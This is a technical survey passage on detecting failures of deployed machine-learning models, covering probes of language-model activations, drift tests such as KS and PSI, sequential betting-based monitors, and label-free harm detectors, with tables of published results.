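Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found the opposite result on hallucinations, or false answers given as fact. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and compared probes with confidence computed from the probabilities of the words in each answer. Confidence did better on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The AUROCs were 76.1% and 66.0% for Pythia-6.9B, and 75.2% and 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. (These figures come from the paper's results table, while its text gives larger gaps of 15.7 and 8.7 points.)

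The probes in this comparison were trained and tested on questions from the same set, so distribution shift cannot explain why they did worse. The result probably differs from that of *Legible Failures* because the two used different scores. In their main test of 16 models, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the probe's confidence alone beat the model's confidence by an average of only 0.3 points. Comparing the probe's answer with the model's raised this advantage to 7.9 points.

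The tasks also differ. The names and tasks were in the prompt, so the activations could contain the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one, whereas a model that never learned a trivia fact has no right answer for a probe to find. In the trivia test that Roy and colleagues ran, probes had the practical advantage of giving a warning before the model wrote its first word, but the warning was weak, with an AUROC of 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

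Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes under larger changes. They asked language models whether a program was correct and tried to predict whether the verdict was right. Their best probe reads only the activation directions that control the verdict. To find these directions, they copied part of the activations from the model's run on one program into its run on another, and looked for the part that changed the second verdict to match the first.

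With Qwen3-Coder-30B, this probe's AUROC was higher than that of the model's confidence, by 11 points on familiar programming languages and 9 points on new ones. Restricting the probe to these directions may have removed others that mainly reflect the programming language. But the advantage was not consistent on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Campos and colleagues also found no predictor of the verdict that transferred reliably between algorithm puzzles and practical tasks using software libraries.

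## Statistical tests on a stream of inputs

A monitor can also judge many inputs together. One slightly hazy picture of a fox is weak evidence of a change, because clear pictures vary too. If a thousand pictures in a row are slightly hazier than the training images, the weather or the lens has probably changed. A statistical test can detect such a change even when no single picture looks unusual, but the test alone doesn't show whether the change matters.

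### Comparing recent inputs with a stored sample

A two-sample test compares a stored sample of known inputs with a sample of recent ones, and calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one number per input, such as a picture's brightness. If $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ is the share of stored inputs with a value of at most $z$, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ is the same share for recent inputs, the test measures the widest gap between them:

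$$D=\max_z\left|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

Suppose 40% of the stored pictures and 55% of 200 recent ones are darker than some brightness level. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of brightness is then at least 0.15. With a very large stored sample, chance alone would produce a largest gap above 0.096 only 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would report a change.

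An image has thousands of pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a few numbers and ran a separate KS test on each of those numbers. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, they divided the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). They simulated noise, rotations, adversarial attacks and a shortage of one class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tried several ways of reducing the images. Using the classifier's softmax probabilities, which a deployed system computes anyway, worked best. The table gives the share of shifts detected with this method.

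| Strength of shift | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Shifts that affected only some of the inputs were also harder to detect. The detection rate was 61% with 50 inputs when every input had changed, but only 54% with 1,000 inputs when one in ten had changed.

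With enough data, the test also detects harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from one side and tested it on photographs from the other side. The test correctly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

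### False alarms from daily testing

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. Over 100 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

An operator could spread the 5% over all future tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider giving test number $i$ a share of $6/(\pi^2i^2)$, because these shares add up to one. But the hundredth test would then run at a level of 0.0003%, and only a very clear change would set it off. In their simulations, an uncorrected method checked after every new data point soon exceeded its intended error rate. The corrected version was much less sensitive than a method designed for continuous checking.

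In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over simulated 30-day periods. Each day's batch came from the same census records as the reference, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the records and measured the share of days on which each detector detected the change.

One of the five detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into ten bins and compares the share of stored records in each bin, $p_b$, with the share of recent ones, $q_b$:

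$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{b}(q_b-p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

By convention, a value above 0.2 triggers an alarm. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish recent records from stored ones and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 60%.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, 50 records a day | False-alarm days in 30, 200 records a day | Days caught, ages up 5 years | Days caught, ages up 20 years |
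|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

PSI's false alarms come from using the same threshold for every batch size. With ten bins and $n$ records, chance alone gives PSI an average value of roughly $9/n$, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. The census data has 14 features, so in a batch of 50, at least one feature's PSI will nearly always exceed 0.2.

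The low false-alarm counts for KS, LSDD and MMD are harder to interpret. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced these tests' false alarms, but the counts in the tables are identical with and without it. A single test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. KS averaged 0.22 over all batch sizes, which is about what the paper's corrected level of 0.7% should produce. Both sets of results may therefore come from the corrected threshold, in which case they don't show how often the uncorrected tests raise false alarms.

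### Evidence that accumulates

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated checking by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before each input arrives, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 however long the betting goes on. Great wealth is therefore evidence of a change. Ville's inequality makes this precise for wealth $M_t$ after $t$ inputs:

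$$P\left(M_t\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, and the chance of ever getting there is $p$. The average final wealth is then at least $100p$. Fair bets can't raise the average above 1, so $p$ is at most 1%. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 can look at the total after every input and still have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life.

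For the bets to be fair, the gambler needs a quantity whose distribution is known when nothing has changed. Most of these tests use ranks. They score how strange each input is and compute the share of inputs so far that are at least as strange, called a conformal p-value. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple bet on strange inputs multiplies the wealth by

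$$1-(p-0.5)$$

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, and the average multiplier over all p-values is 1. If fog gave 14 pictures in a row a p-value of 0.1, the wealth would grow from 1 to 111 and trigger an alarm.

Ranks can miss a lasting shift when the comparison set keeps growing. Foggy pictures, for example, stop ranking as unusual once many of them have arrived. The same can happen with a detector that updates its reference. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a rank-based test without earlier data also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first input.

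### Testing for a rise in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid both problems by testing the model's error rate directly. From labelled data collected before deployment, they compute an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate. During use they keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began, built so that it holds at all times at once. The alarm condition is

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon$$

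where $\varepsilon$ is the rise in errors the operator will tolerate. If $U$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm once it is confident that the average error rate exceeds 15%.

This test requires independent inputs and a limit on the loss from any single error, but the inputs may drift in any way. Its main practical drawback is that it needs correct labels for at least some inputs, though the labels can arrive late.

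On altered handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, the test consistently raised alarms when the digits had moved within the frame, but not when they had motion blur or added zigzag lines. To a person, moving a digit looks like the least harmful of these changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitored a classifier that gives a set of possible labels for each image, using CIFAR-10 images with three levels of fog, and counted an error when the set left out the right label. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the error rate by more than the 5 points they allowed.

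The average error rate since monitoring began can be slow to reflect a late problem. If a classifier has a 10% error rate on its first 10,000 pictures and 30% afterwards, the average takes about 3,300 more pictures to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that avoids this delay by starting a new test at every input. Its guarantee covers the average time until a false alarm, but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

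### Discounting harmless changes with labels

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, return to betting on ranks but try to discount mild changes in the inputs. WATCH runs two tests side by side. One looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, a small network learns how much more common each kind of input has become:

$$\hat w(x)\approx\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

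The main test ranks the model's prediction errors, and it now gives each earlier case the weight $\hat w(x)$. Suppose a hospital that uses a sepsis predictor starts to admit more young adults. The test then gives earlier young adults more weight, and it raises no alarm if the predictor's errors on the new patients resemble its errors on those earlier ones. It raises an alarm if the same kinds of patients start to have different outcomes, or if the new patients are so unlike earlier ones that no weighting can correct for the difference. When only the main test raises an alarm, a change in outcomes is the more likely cause.

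On a survey of medical spending, the ordinary rank test raised an alarm after a shift that had not harmed the predictions, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary test raised an alarm when less than half of the pictures had a slight brightness change. WATCH did not, but it did raise an alarm when 70% of the pictures had the strongest change.

WATCH also detected changes faster than the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas on three datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. It needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs, compared with 537, 603 and 803, when both tests had a 1% limit on lifetime false alarms. WATCH can react to any change in the ranks, while the other test requires evidence that errors have risen. The gap was much smaller under a looser standard, an average of 20,000 inputs before a false alarm. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 inputs, and the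 other test needed 111, 154 and 193.

WATCH needs a label for every input it tests, and its guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues later found that their main theorem also needed an assumption they had left out, that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They gave a counterexample with three observations and added the assumption, which their own application already satisfied.

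### Monitoring calibration

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, applies the betting method to models that forecast a number, such as tomorrow's demand, as a probability distribution. After each outcome $y$, the monitor, PITMonitor, computes

$$u=\hat F(y)$$

which is the probability the model had given to a value of $y$ or less. For a well-calibrated model, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests only whether the distribution of $u$ stays the same, so a badly calibrated but stable model doesn't set it off. A model whose calibration improves can.

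The time of the change is unknown, so PITMonitor starts a new series of bets at every input. The series starting at input $\tau$ gets a weight of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$, and these weights add up to one. A series starting at input 2,500 has a weight of about one in 6 million, so it must grow about 125 million-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20 on its own. Because winnings compound, this takes only about six times as long as growing 20-fold at the same steady rate.

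Farran tested PITMonitor and seven standard drift detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 inputs before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows the average detection delay, measured in number of inputs, for four of them.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, slowly spreading change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
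| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 | 172 | 656 |

PITMonitor kept its false alarm rate below its 5% limit and detected the change in every stream that had not already had a false alarm. ADWIN, which compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent data, was faster and had fewer false alarms. It doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over the whole stream, so they could accumulate in a longer one, but 2,500 inputs are too few to show this. Four of the seven standard detectors, all at their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams.

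PITMonitor needs the true outcomes, and its proof assumes that values of $u$ are independent and identically distributed until the change. It can miss brief problems because it needs time to accumulate evidence. Changes after a long stable period are also harder to detect, because the bets have adapted to the old pattern and the new values gradually join the comparison set.

### What the lifetime guarantee leaves out

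The guarantee limits alarms only when nothing has changed, so a test can still raise alarms about harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow increases in the share of one class in a two-class problem. An increase from 10% to 45% did little harm to the classifier, while one from 50% to 85% caused many more errors. A rank-based test behaved similarly in both cases, even though its scores used the true labels.

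The guarantee can also fail if its assumptions are false. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that the scores a monitor reads may depend on each other, because a forecaster's errors often do, and that adapting the model during use can increase this dependence. The same can happen with a wildlife camera, because one fox may appear in 20 pictures in a row and the light fades every evening. Runs of similar p-values then let the gambler win even though the site hasn't changed. Testing one picture per visit would reduce the dependence between pictures but not remove the daily cycle.

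A stream test also doesn't flag individual inputs. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method can't decide whether any given image is unfamiliar. If one picture in a thousand shows a novel animal, those pictures can widen the KS gap by at most 0.001. Even with a very large stored sample, it takes about 1.8 million pictures to distinguish a gap that small from chance. By then, a camera network would have taken about 1,800 pictures of novel animals without flagging any of them.

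Changes within a small group of inputs can be hidden in the same way. In *DriftGuard*, a system for moderating online comments, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall language may hardly change while abuse aimed at particular groups increases. They therefore add separate monitors for such abuse, for the classifier's uncertainty and for missed toxic comments. Missed toxic comments are the closest of these to the harm that matters, but measuring them directly requires labels.

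### Estimating harm without labels

Without labels, a monitor cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. In an example from Prinster and colleagues, a new strain of bacteria could make sepsis more severe in children, but the ages that a simple predictor uses would look the same as before. Label-free methods therefore have to assume that harmful changes also affect the inputs or the model's response to them.

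*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones in a sequential test. It calibrates the alarm threshold so that the estimates don't have to be perfect, but they still have to rise when real errors do, which is hard to check in conditions without labels.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement instead. Their monitor, D3M, gives the classifier a last layer that produces a distribution of logits. From this distribution it draws $K$ alternative sets of predictions for a batch of $m$ inputs. It then finds the set that differs most from the classifier's own predictions $\bar y_i$:

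$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\right]$$

D3M raises an alarm if $\phi$ is higher than it is in, say, 90% of batches of held-out known data. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it has to keep the training data and retrain models during use. The table shows how often D3M and four other monitors detected shifts that had made a model less accurate, with batches of 50 inputs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%.

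| Monitor | Heart patients at other hospitals | Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Ensemble of networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Test on softmax outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |

Disagreement worked on both the slides and the new CIFAR-10 images. The relative Mahalanobis distance worked well on the slides, where staining and equipment differ between hospitals. It failed on the new CIFAR-10 images, which look much like the old ones but are harder to classify.

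D3M's results were less stable than those of the other monitors. On the heart data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. It would probably miss the classifier's high-confidence errors, since the alternative predictions would mostly agree with the wrong label. Because D3M applies a fixed threshold to each batch, its false alarms add up over time, like those of any test repeated daily.

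Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, did about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, its performance fell, and D3M and the other monitors all detected the shift.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests another label-free monitor, CALD, on networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. On most datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts and raised no alarm for harmless ones, but it raised false alarms on some. In a simulation with two features, shifting the inputs along the boundary between two classes did not harm the predictions. CALD still raised alarms when these shifts were large, though not when they were small, so it was responding partly to how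 unfamiliar the inputs were, even though it was designed to detect harm.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating how much a shift has harmed a model's performance requires knowing the shift's cause. Its example is a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity can fall because users listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault replaces real activity with zeros, which doesn't. One method of estimating performance reweights old labelled users to match the new activity levels, assuming that behaviour has changed. Another matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, assuming that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

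| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the cause it assumed, but in the other two cases it did worse than assuming no change. Similarly, when a camera's pictures get darker, the cause could be shorter days or a dirty lens. Logs of the equipment or the data pipeline can help identify the cause, and Leest and colleagues use such logs to simulate both kinds of change on labelled data.

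A few labels may help more than a more elaborate label-free method. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with synthetic ones and still limits the chance of a false alarm under continuous monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell recent inputs from stored ones, then having a person label the inputs it most confidently classifies as recent. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs was enough for a good estimate of the model's accuracy on the shifted data.
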